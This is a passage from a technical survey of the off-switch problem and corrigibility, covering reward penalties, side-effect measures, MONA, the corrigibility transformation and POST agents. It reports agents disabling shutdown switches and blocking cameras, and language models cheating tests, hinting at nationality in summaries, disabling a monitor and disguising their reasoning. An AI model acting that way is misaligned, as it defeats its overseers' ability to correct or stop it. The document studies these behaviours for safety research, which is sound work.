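Exact compensation stops the off-switch machine from disabling its switch, but its return falls from 9 to 5.26. Any other reward function that makes the machine work and never disable its switch leads to the same behavior, and therefore the same loss of 3.74. A designer can choose how to remove the incentive, but the task and the environment determine the minimum loss.

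### Adding up the action gaps

The action gaps determine this price. Let D(s) be the return that a policy loses, compared with an optimal policy, when it starts in s. If the policy takes action a in s, part of the loss comes from that action and the rest from what the policy does later:

D(s) = gap(s, a) + γ × (expected D(s′))

Expanding D(s′) in the same way, and then each later loss, leaves only gaps:

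D(s₀) = the expected value of gap₀ + γgap₁ + γ²gap₂ + …

Here gap₀ is the gap of the policy's first action, gap₁ that of its second, and so on. A machine that never disables its switch is still in W after t steps with probability 0.9ᵗ, so its discounted visits to W add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26. The machine loses 0.71 per visit, so its total discounted loss is 0.71 × 5.26 = 3.74.

Suppose the owner subtracts a one-off penalty p from the reward for disabling the switch. Disabling is then worth 9 − p and never disabling is still worth 5.26, so the penalty removes the incentive only if p is above 3.74. A penalty slightly above the action gap of 0.71 is not enough. If p is 1, disabling is worth 8, while working for one step first is worth 1 + 0.81 × 8 = 7.48. The penalty narrows the gap by only 0.19p because a machine that works first will usually incur the penalty one step later.

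Once the penalty p is above 3.74, raising it further makes no difference. The machine leaves its switch alone, so it never incurs the penalty, and its return under the original reward stays at 5.26.

Never disabling the switch loses more of the original reward as the chance of shutdown rises. At a 2% chance per step, it returns 8.47, a loss of 0.53. At 50%, the loss is 7.18. These figures count every shutdown as a loss because the original reward gives 1 for each step of work, even if the work does harm. If people mostly press the switch when the machine is doing damage, the real loss is smaller and could even be negative.

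### A charge that the agent gets back

A designer might try to penalise power directly, by giving each state a power score and charging the agent when its score rises. Suppose P scores 1, the other states score 0, and the charge for each step is

100 × (γ × next score − current score)

The charge for disabling the switch is then 90. The charge for each later step in P is 100 × (0.9 − 1) = −10, so the machine gains 10 per step. Discounted to the step when it disables the switch, these gains total 90 and cancel the first charge. The charge is potential-based shaping, with a potential of −100 times the score, so replacing 100 with a larger number would not change the optimal policy.

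Leaving γ out of the formula makes the penalty effective, because the machine then loses 100 on entering P and gets nothing back, so it leaves the switch alone. A designer could easily overlook this difference, since the two formulas change the reward by almost the same amount at any one step when γ is close to 1.

### Penalties for side effects

Research on penalties of this kind began with a different problem, accidental damage. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase because its reward function doesn't penalize breaking it. Researchers wanted a general penalty for disrupting the world, so that designers wouldn't have to list every possible accident.

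Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Let reach(s, x) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from s to x. The relative reachability penalty is

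the average over all states x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The agent pays this, multiplied by a weight β, for making states harder to reach. It pays nothing for making them easier to reach.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalise any change in how well the agent could pursue them. They call this attainable utility preservation (AUP):

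R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ is the action value under the i-th auxiliary reward function, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A third method adds a reward instead of a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suppose that the agent will later receive another task, not yet known, in the same environment. At each step before the current task ends, they add

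β(1 − γ) × the average over possible goals i of Vᵢ(s)

where Vᵢ(s) is the value of s when the only reward is 1 for reaching goal i. An agent that breaks the vase loses the part of this reward that comes from goals involving the vase.

None of these additions is potential-based. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to every endless route from a given starting state. If the baseline is inaction, an agent that does nothing receives no relative reachability or AUP penalty. If either penalty were a form of shaping, its total would therefore be zero on every other route too. Since the penalties are never negative, they would have to be zero at every step. The future-task reward isn't shaping either, because it keeps accumulating while the agent stays in a state with many options, and no later term cancels it.

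### The off-switch gridworld

Avoiding side effects and avoiding power are different aims, so a penalty on side effects can fail to stop an agent from gaining power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested this in a small grid called Correction. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, but the episode ends early unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. They gave the AUP agents 30 random auxiliary reward functions and a λ of 0.67.

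| Method | What it compares the agent's action with | What it penalises | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | nothing | nothing | disabled |
| AUP | doing nothing now and for several steps | any change | left alone |
| AUP, inaction baseline | never having acted | any change | left alone |
| AUP, decreases only | doing nothing now and for several steps | losses | disabled |
| Relative reachability | never having acted | losses | disabled |
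| AUP, starting-state baseline | the starting state | any change | disabled |
| AUP, model-free | doing nothing for one step | any change | disabled |

The methods that penalise only losses fail because an agent that avoids shutdown gains abilities, compared with being off, and loses none. The model-free version fails because it compares an action with idling for only one step. For example, if the off-switch machine can also idle in W, and the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step it is on, disabling the switch has an auxiliary value of 10. Idling for one step has an auxiliary value of 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, because the machine could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 0.9, so an unscaled penalty with a weight of 1 is well below the 3.74 needed. After nine steps of idling, however, the machine is still on with a probability of only 0.39, and its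 average auxiliary value is 3.9. The difference is then 6.1, which is enough.

In Correction, an agent cannot both leave the switch alone and reach the goal, so the two successful methods earned none of the task reward. The starting-state and model-free versions also left the switch alone, but only when λ, which sets the size of the penalty, was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and receives a penalty of exactly λ. That leaves a reward of 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. At those values the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal, even in environments without an off-switch.

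A later version of the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues reports results for the same environment. With an inaction baseline, the agent again disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered all changes. Every penalty with a starting-state baseline also prevented the agent from disabling the switch, unlike in the other experiment. The penalty weights may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty. They caution that penalising every change can also stop an agent from making desirable ones.

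The future-task method can give an agent a reason to interfere with people. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards someone who will eat it. An agent with the basic future-task reward took the dish off the belt in every episode, because eaten sushi makes some future tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues stopped the interference by giving the agent no credit for doing better on a future task than it could have done after following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They show that, in environments without randomness, this corrected reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it should also fail to protect an off-switch.

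### Larger environments

The gridworlds in these experiments had at most dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns of cells. They measured how much it disturbed green cells, which its reward function ignored, and compared the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

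| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier version | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns among randomly spawning cells | 39% | 11% higher |

In two of the four tasks, the agent with the penalty earned more of the original reward. This can happen only if the agent hasn't already learned a policy that maximises that reward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suggest that the penalty may have acted as a shaping reward, meaning that it helped the agent learn faster. It was not potential-based shaping, and when they made it heavy enough the agent stopped moving entirely. The experiment showed that an agent can be penalised for losing options in a complex environment with little loss of the original reward. It had no off-switch, so it didn't show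 whether the same is true of a penalty for avoiding shutdown.

### What more recent experiments have measured

Several researchers have since studied the power of the people around an AI system rather than the system's own power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one person in a 5 × 5 grid that also contained a bystander. They measured each person's empowerment, meaning how much information that person's actions carry about the state they will be in a few steps later. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grids, depending on its abilities and objective. The highest figure came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps and was trained to help the user reach an inferred goal.

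Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 grids. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those grids and had no significant effect in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. They weighted the two people equally and note that there is no obvious correct weighting. Choosing λ involves the same difficulty, except that here one person loses reward to protect another.

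*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops an objective that aggregates power across a population and over time. Both make human power the AI system's objective, instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for some other task. A system that protects human power this way forgoes whatever else it could have done for people.

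Experiments with language models have measured the effects of two other kinds of penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do each other favours that can harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of these favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same amount, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

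*RLVP* (2026) reports almost no loss of performance from penalizing rule violations. Its agents learned administrative and customer-service tasks with a reward for the outcome and a penalty for breaking rules along the way, such as changing something before reading it. Nearly all their episodes were free of violations, and they still usually succeeded. In a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the model rarely solved those tasks with or without it, so that result is weak evidence of how the penalty affects performance. The rules were chosen to be neutral to the outcome, and following them rules out few useful strategies. Leaving an off-switch alone would reduce performance as little only where it, too, is neutral to the outcome and rules out few useful strategies.

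Thorstad describes a method closer to the off-switch problem. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained gridworld agents with a reward meant to remove any preference between longer and shorter runs, and the agents learned to be almost maximally neutral and useful. But an agent can make the best use of a run of any given length and still lose a lot of return by not making the run longer. For example, the machine that always works in W earns the maximum reward at every step before shutdown, yet its return is 3.74 below the optimum.

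### Giving safety strict priority

If a penalty keeps growing, the agent eventually puts avoiding it ahead of everything else. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an agent on this principle. Its utility has five parts:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

In order, these reward deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having little impact (measured by a version of AUP) and doing the task. Each weight is smaller than the one before. The weights must also be far enough apart that no gain in the later parts can make up for a loss in an earlier one. For deference, the condition is

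α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

where B is the largest size that the task utility can have. This is why finite weights can give strict priority. In the off-switch example no return exceeds 10, so a penalty above 10 is certain to work even if the owner can't calculate the exact price.

Nayebi analyses a one-round game in which an assistant can act immediately, wait for approval or shut itself down, and proves that it always waits, leaves the off switch working and tells the truth. If the human reliably refuses harmful actions and shutdown has a non-negative expected value, the expected task utility is also at least zero, but the guarantee does not limit how far performance can fall below the optimum. The model also leaves out the burden of getting a person's approval before the assistant acts.

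Another theorem extends the result to many rounds, with learned approximations of the five parts. It assumes that each of three safety margins is larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of those margins is always smaller than α₄, while the sum is always larger than 4α₄. The assumption can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. As stated, the theorem doesn't cover an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, or even one that plans only a few steps ahead.

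Strict priority also sacrifices useful work when no useful action is perfectly safe. Suppose each step of work has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the switch, and idling has none. A machine that puts the switch before everything else will idle until somebody shuts it down, so its return falls from 5.26 to 0. With a finite penalty for jamming the switch, the machine keeps working unless the penalty exceeds about a million. An owner who would accept that small a risk should therefore choose a large but finite penalty, and setting its size requires some idea of how much a working switch is worth.

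### Shortening the horizon

The machine also leaves its switch alone if γ is below about 0.76. If the owner trains it with a γ of 0.7 but still judges its work with a γ of 0.9, its return is 5.26, the same as with a penalty.

But a short horizon also discourages harmless investments. Suppose the machine can spend a step in W sharpening its tools, at the usual risk of shutdown, and then earn 1.5 for each step of work. For a machine that never disables its switch, sharpening raises the return from 5.26 to 0.81 × 1.5/0.19 = 6.39. If γ is lowered to 0.7, sharpening is worth only 2.55 and working with blunt tools is worth 2.70, so the machine never sharpens them. The owner loses a further 1.13, which a penalty on disabling the switch would have avoided.

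*ProCredit* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained on multi-turn tasks. Discounting made them use fewer turns, and they lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard tasks. Shaping doesn't shorten the horizon this way. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), models that learned from a reward for immediate progress behaved like planners that look one step ahead. Models that learned from the final outcome behaved much like optimal long-range planners, even when the reward included a potential-based shaping term.

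Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of foresight while training a short-sighted agent. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval

and ignores all later rewards. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the long run. The agent can therefore learn to invest in the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

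One of the three test environments resembles the off-switch example. In Camera Dropbox, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can keep the episode going and earn the reward twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera. An ordinary agent learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. Longer optimisation horizons made blocking the camera more likely. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which narrowed the range of horizons that were both safe and useful.

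The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning more reward if the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. In the other environment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them using only the summaries. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The model trained with MONA didn't, and it earned about as much reward as is possible without that information. MONA therefore earned less of the original reward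 than ordinary training in both environments. In the coding task, the designers were still better off with MONA, because the measured reward was a poor guide to what they wanted.

The approval itself must not favour power-seeking. Suppose the overseer of the off-switch machine approves of each action in proportion to the work it will lead to, assuming that the machine never disables its switch in W. Working is then worth 5.26 in total. But a machine in P would work for ever, so disabling the switch is worth 9, and the short-sighted machine disables it. The overseer has to object to this for some reason other than its effect on the amount of work. Basing approval on actual results is risky too. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the decision-maker act on each summary, and the hidden hints returned.

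MONA's developers acknowledge that it may prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseers don't understand. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures were still limited and easier to detect.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how much MONA's results depend on the quality of approval. In the data released from the original experiment, a neural-network agent given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. MONA with perfect approval reduced this to 0%, and the agent did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it. The best agent trained this way also never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended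 only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible, since these runs had at most 3,072 steps and the original had about a million. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much performance is lost by using learned approval.

### Changing the attitude to risk

A designer can also transform the return as a whole, so that the agent maximises the expected value of u(G) for some increasing function u. This preserves the ranking of guaranteed returns, so the optimal policies stay the same in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, the optimal policies can depend on the shape of u. If u is concave, so that each extra unit of return adds less to u than the one before, the agent is averse to risk.

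Making the machine risk-averse can create an incentive to disable its switch, because shutdown is one of the risks it faces. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the original machine leaves the switch alone, because always working returns 9.17 on average, while disabling the switch returns a certain 9. But always working is a gamble, because the machine might be shut down after one step with a return of 1. If u is the logarithm, the transformed machine values this gamble the same as a certain return of about 8.8, so it prefers to disable the switch.

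At the original 10% risk, risk aversion doesn't remove the incentive as long as the machine always prefers a higher return to a lower one. A risk-averse machine values a gamble at no more than its average return, which is 5.26 for always working, while disabling the switch guarantees a return of 9.

A cap on the return is an extreme kind of risk aversion, under which increases beyond a certain point are worth nothing. If the cap is 1, the machine reaches it with one step of work and has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to do any more work. If the cap is 5, the machine needs seven steps of work to reach it, and somebody may shut it down before then. Disabling the switch immediately is again the only way to be certain of reaching the cap.

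Making the machine risk-seeking doesn't reliably remove the incentive either. Suppose the machine maximizes the probability that its return exceeds 9.5. Disabling the switch immediately returns only 9. If it never disables the switch, it has to last for 29 steps of work, which has a probability of about 5%. Its best plan is to work for seven steps and then disable the switch, which succeeds 48% of the time.

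## Changing behaviour only where task performance does not depend on it

In the off-switch example, stopping the machine from disabling its switch lowers task performance by 3.74, because no optimal policy leaves the switch alone. In some other environments, at least one optimal policy does not seek power, so a designer can remove the power-seeking without lowering task performance.

Preserving task performance is a weaker requirement than preserving the set of optimal policies, so a designer can sometimes remove power-seeking without reducing performance. An agent that follows an optimal policy for the new reward function performs as well as before if every such policy was also optimal under the old one, so the new set can be smaller. Suppose a deterministic policy π was optimal under the old reward function and never seeks power. The designer can give a reward of 0 for the action π takes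 in each state and −1 for any other action. Then π is the only optimal policy, and the agent loses none of the original return. If every policy that was optimal under the old reward function seeks power, no new reward function can remove power-seeking without reducing the original return.

### Ties

When the chance of shutdown is 1 in 81 per step, always working returns 1/(1 − 0.9 × 80/81) = 9, the same as disabling the switch. Suppose the owner adds 0.001 to the reward for each step of work in W. Always working is now worth 9.009, so the machine leaves the switch alone, and its return under the original reward is still 9. The change isn't policy-preserving, because policies that might disable the switch are no longer optimal. A bonus of 0.001 for disabling the switch would also keep the original return at 9, but the machine would then always disable it.

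An exact tie like this is a coincidence. If the chance of shutdown is 1.5%, always working returns 8.81, so leaving the switch alone lowers the return by 0.19, and the bonus has to be more than about 0.02 per step to outweigh that loss.

Ties are more common when the reward function ignores the difference between two actions. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two equally fast corridors, and can pick up the control room keys in one of them without slowing down. If the keys don't help with deliveries, a tiny penalty for taking them is enough to make the robot leave them, and its deliveries don't suffer. But if the keys would make later deliveries more reliable, there is no tie, and the penalty has to outweigh that benefit to change what the robot does. A designer can therefore use ties to remove only power-seeking that doesn't help with the task. This doesn't remove instrumental incentives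 to seek power, which exist only when power helps with the task.

### States the agent never visits

An optimal policy has to get the best return even from states the agent never enters. Suppose the machine starts in P and can open a panel there, which earns nothing and returns it to W. Working in P forever is worth 10, while opening the panel and then disabling the switch again is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The machine therefore never enters W, although its policy is to disable the switch if it does. A penalty of 20 for disabling the switch would change the policy in W and leave the return from P at 10.

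Skalse and colleagues identify every reward change that does not change the paths such an agent takes, assuming it uses all its optimal actions. Their earlier condition on Ψ, the new value function, must still hold for some choice of optimal actions in each state. These must be the old optimal actions in states the agent visits, but the designer can choose them freely elsewhere.

Rewards in unvisited states can still change behaviour if they make those states worth entering. Suppose the owner raises the reward for working in W instead of penalising disabling the switch. Above 1.71 a step, a machine in W leaves its switch alone, but above 2.11, a machine in P opens the panel to get to W. At 3 a step, W is worth 15.79 and opening the panel is worth 14.21, so to prevent this the owner would also have to penalise opening the panel by more than 4.21.

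Stopping the machine from disabling the switch doesn't reduce task performance only if the machine never enters W. If the panel has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling open at each step in P, performance drops by about 0.03. This is far less than 3.74, because the machine rarely enters W.

This freedom also makes the machine harder to check, because while the panel stays shut, a machine that would disable its switch in W behaves exactly like one that wouldn't.

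### When the environment changes

Two reward functions can also give the same action values in one environment and different ones in another. S′-redistribution, which spreads an action's average reward differently over the possible next states, leaves every action value unchanged as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose those probabilities differ for some states and actions in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever average rewards one picks for those states and actions, some redistribution of the original reward function produces them in the new environment without altering any action value in the old one.

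Suppose the machine trains in an environment where the chance of shutdown is 1% per step. Always working is worth 9.17, so it leaves the switch alone. Now suppose it has instead learned a reward function that gives 0.8 for working when it stays on and 20.8 when somebody shuts it down. The average reward for working is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 20.8 = 1, so its behaviour in training is the same as under the original rewards.

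The owner then moves the machine to a safer site, where the chance of shutdown is 0.5%. Under the original rewards, always working would be worth 9.57 there, and the machine would still leave the switch alone. Under the learned rewards, a step of work now earns 0.9 on average, so always working is worth 8.61. Disabling the switch is worth 9, so the machine disables it.

A designer could use the same effect deliberately. If training has a 10% chance of shutdown, rewards of 3 for staying on and −17 for shutdown average 1, and the machine disables its switch as before. At a site with a 5% chance of shutdown, the same rewards average 2, always working is worth 13.79, and the machine leaves the switch alone. Performance is unchanged in training but falls at the new site, where, under the original rewards, leaving the switch alone returns 6.90 and disabling it would return 9.

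These examples require rewards that depend on the next state. But Skalse and colleagues point out that even without such rewards, there are no guarantees if the agent can reach very different states in the new environment. How the learning algorithm generalises will mostly determine what the agent has learned to value in those states.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine what this could mean for shutdown. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training is optimal. Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both compatible with the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to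 the end.

Their theorem is about an agent that enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. It makes these assumptions:

- the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training
- rewards depend only on the state and are never negative
- the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once
- the agent could reach n other states and keep returning to each, with a discount factor high enough for the repeated visits to count for more than a single visit

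If a compatible reward function makes shutdown optimal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any one of the n states gives another compatible function, because training involved neither state, but the agent now does better by avoiding shutdown. The n possible swaps give n different reward functions, and no two starting functions lead to the same one. Ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown. For example, suppose there are nine such states plus the shutdown state. If exactly one of the ten has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the agent shuts down in one case out of ten.

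This fraction is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible reward functions, which Krakovna and Kramar list as a simplifying assumption. The assumption is strong, because a learning algorithm may be much more likely to extend a goal to new states in some ways than in others. Thorstad's objection to counting permutations applies here too. The assumption about negative rewards also matters, because shutdown can be the best option if it ends a series of negative rewards. But even without a random choice of reward function, the theorem implies that good behaviour in training is compatible with avoiding shutdown later. A designer who writes the reward function directly can set the rewards in the new states to favour shutdown without affecting performance in training, but doesn't have that control when the agent learns its goal from training.

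### Performance if nobody asks for a shutdown

So far, task performance has meant expected return under the original reward function, so work left undone after a shutdown lowers it. An owner who wants the machine to stop on request may not count this lost work as a failure. If performance is measured only when no shutdown signal comes, a machine that always works earns 10, and one that first disables its switch earns 9 because disabling it takes a step.

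Counting only the reward before the first shutdown request would not be enough, because the machine can affect when that request comes. In the original example, a machine that disables its switch never receives a request and still scores 9, while a machine that always works scores 5.26. For working to score higher, the machine must be unable to gain anything by preventing requests. Hudson's corrigibility transformation achieves this by letting the machine refuse requests without losing reward.

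### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal, which consists of a reward function and a discount factor. People send updates through designated channels. The transformation has four steps.

1. Give the agent a second choice with every action, to refuse or accept any update that arrives during it. Refusing costs nothing.
2. Calculate the value of each action under the original goal, assuming that the agent refuses updates both now and later.
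3. Make this value the agent's immediate reward for the action, whether it refuses or accepts, and set its discount factor to 0.
4. Add a small bonus δ whenever it accepts.

The transformed reward is therefore

R_C(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)
R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

Here Q is the action value under the original goal. In the off-switch example, suppose the switch now sends a request that the machine can refuse.

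| Choice in W | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept | 9.1 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the switch and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch and accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

Under the original goal, the machine works and refuses requests. It has no reason to use a step to disable the switch, since it can ignore requests without penalty. Under the transformed goal, it works and accepts requests. Any positive δ has this effect, because both ways of accepting earn the same bonus. A large reward for actually being shut down, however, could lead the machine to seek shutdown.

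Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the optimal actions would always stay the same were the goal guaranteed to survive updates sent through designated channels. Under the main theorem, the transformed version of any "basic" goal, one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has, is corrigible. The transformed goal also earns the same expected return under the original goal up to the first update request, provided that an action's effects on the environment don't depend on the agent's goal. This condition could fail if people treated agents with different goals differently, for example by cooperating more with a corrigible one.

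The new goal is corrigible because, with a discount factor of 0, the agent picks the action with the highest R_C. R_C is calculated as if the agent refuses the update, so it stays the same whether or not an accepted update would take effect. The performance result follows because the bonus doesn't change the ranking of the basic actions, such as working and disabling. The transformed agent therefore takes the same basic actions as an agent with the original goal, and the same things happen until the first request arrives. This relies on the theorem's assumption that both agents choose among tied actions with the same probabilities.

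This is consistent with the argument that policy-preserving changes cannot remove power-seeking, because the transformation adds actions to the environment and then changes the optimal choice from refusing to accepting. It also lowers performance under the original measure. With a 10% chance of a request at each step, a machine that refuses earns a return of 10 and one that accepts earns 5.26. The theorem shows no loss because it covers only the return up to the first request.

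The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it gains nothing by choosing an action that would alter its own goal or the way that reward is calculated. Hudson also extends the transformation to agents that create other agents, letting the creator refuse updates to those agents too and penalising it for creating incorrigible ones. This requires a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, which Hudson assumes is available and does not try to define in general.

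Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage an action that prevents requests unless the action also has some downside for the agent, and recommends giving disruption of the update channel at least a small downside. The problem is worse if disrupting the channel benefits the agent. If the machine could earn 1.01 by reusing parts of the switch, the transformed machine would disable it, just as a machine with exact compensation would. Its goal would still be corrigible by Hudson's definition, because the machine would disable the switch to get the parts, not to prevent requests.

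### Tests of the transformation

Hudson first tested the transformation in a gridworld where an agent has to cross a tile that sends a shutdown signal with 90% probability. The agent could refuse the signal or press a button beforehand to disable the tile. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs and never pressed the button. An ordinary agent refused shutdown in 86% of its runs. An agent that could not refuse pressed the button in 80% of its runs, so removing the option to refuse is not enough.

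In a second gridworld, agents earned rewards for picking fruit. If they picked unripe fruit under supervision, they usually received an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid the supervised fruit, and also collected about a third less ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted 98% of updates, and agents with a large bonus for being updated accepted almost as many. When fruit was scarce, the transformed agents accepted 95% and the agents with the bonus accepted 74%. With plentiful fruit, the update replaced a transformed agent's goal after about two of the 32 steps, so the agent spent most of the run without its original goal.

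Hudson also tried a version of the idea on three language models: Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. They received programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, such as recognising the test cases and returning the expected answers. A separate model monitored their reasoning, and the models were told that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. One prompt instructed them to pass the tests without getting caught and explained how to disable the monitor. Another described the transformed goal.

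| Average of the three models | Ordinary goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models may simply have been following instructions. The prompt for the transformed goal told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". Hudson didn't test a prompt that only prohibited disabling it. The change in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because both prompts told the models that disguising their reasoning could help them avoid detection. A model that plans as though nobody will be monitoring it has no reason to hide its plans. But the prompt for the transformed goal left out the instruction not to get caught, which may explain part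 of the change. Most of the change came from Kimi-K2.5, which tried to disguise its reasoning 46.6% of the time under the ordinary goal. Hudson didn't train the language models on transformed rewards, and suggests that doing so would make the behaviour more robust.

### Comparing only runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of runs that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between runs of different lengths.

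An agent made indifferent by exact compensation will prefer one option if that option improves by 0.01, but a POST agent still lacks a preference between runs of different lengths however much one of them improves. Thornley compares this to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still chooses at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single scale of value can represent these choices, so the agent's preferences are incomplete.

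Thornley argues that a POST agent will not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because a competent agent will never be completely certain when shutdown will come. Every option will therefore give some probability, however small, to each possible trajectory length, and the agent will compare the options one length at a time. With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent will be neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything it values just to make some lengths more likely than others.

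In the off-switch example, suppose that shutdown remains possible after the machine disables its switch, but with only a tiny probability at each step. If shutdown comes after one step, a machine that worked has earned 1 and a machine that disabled its switch has earned 0. If it comes after ten steps, the totals are 10 and 9. Disabling the switch means one less step of work however long the run is, so a neutral machine leaves the switch alone. It ignores that disabling the switch makes long runs far more likely.

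Thornley then derives a stronger rule, called Neutrality+, for choices that are better at some lengths and worse at others. An ordinary agent weights the utility u it expects at each length by the probability p of that length. An agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves out the probabilities:

ordinary agent: maximise p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …
Neutrality+: maximise u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …

The designer can scale the utilities to make the agent act as if the lengths had any chosen probabilities, but the agent always acts as if it couldn't change those probabilities. It can still invest in the future. In Thornley's example, an agent can add $1 to a user's account now, or add nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is worth 1 at both lengths, for a total of 2. The second is worth 0 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

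This proposal is also compatible with the argument about policy-preserving changes, because a neutral machine maximises only the reward available at each length, not the original expected return.

### When neutrality fails

Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1% chance of being shut down afterwards, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Stealing pays $1 more whether or not shutdown comes early, so a neutral agent steals, even though this cuts the user's expected gain from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That works for mistakes people can recover from, but retraining can't undo harm already done.

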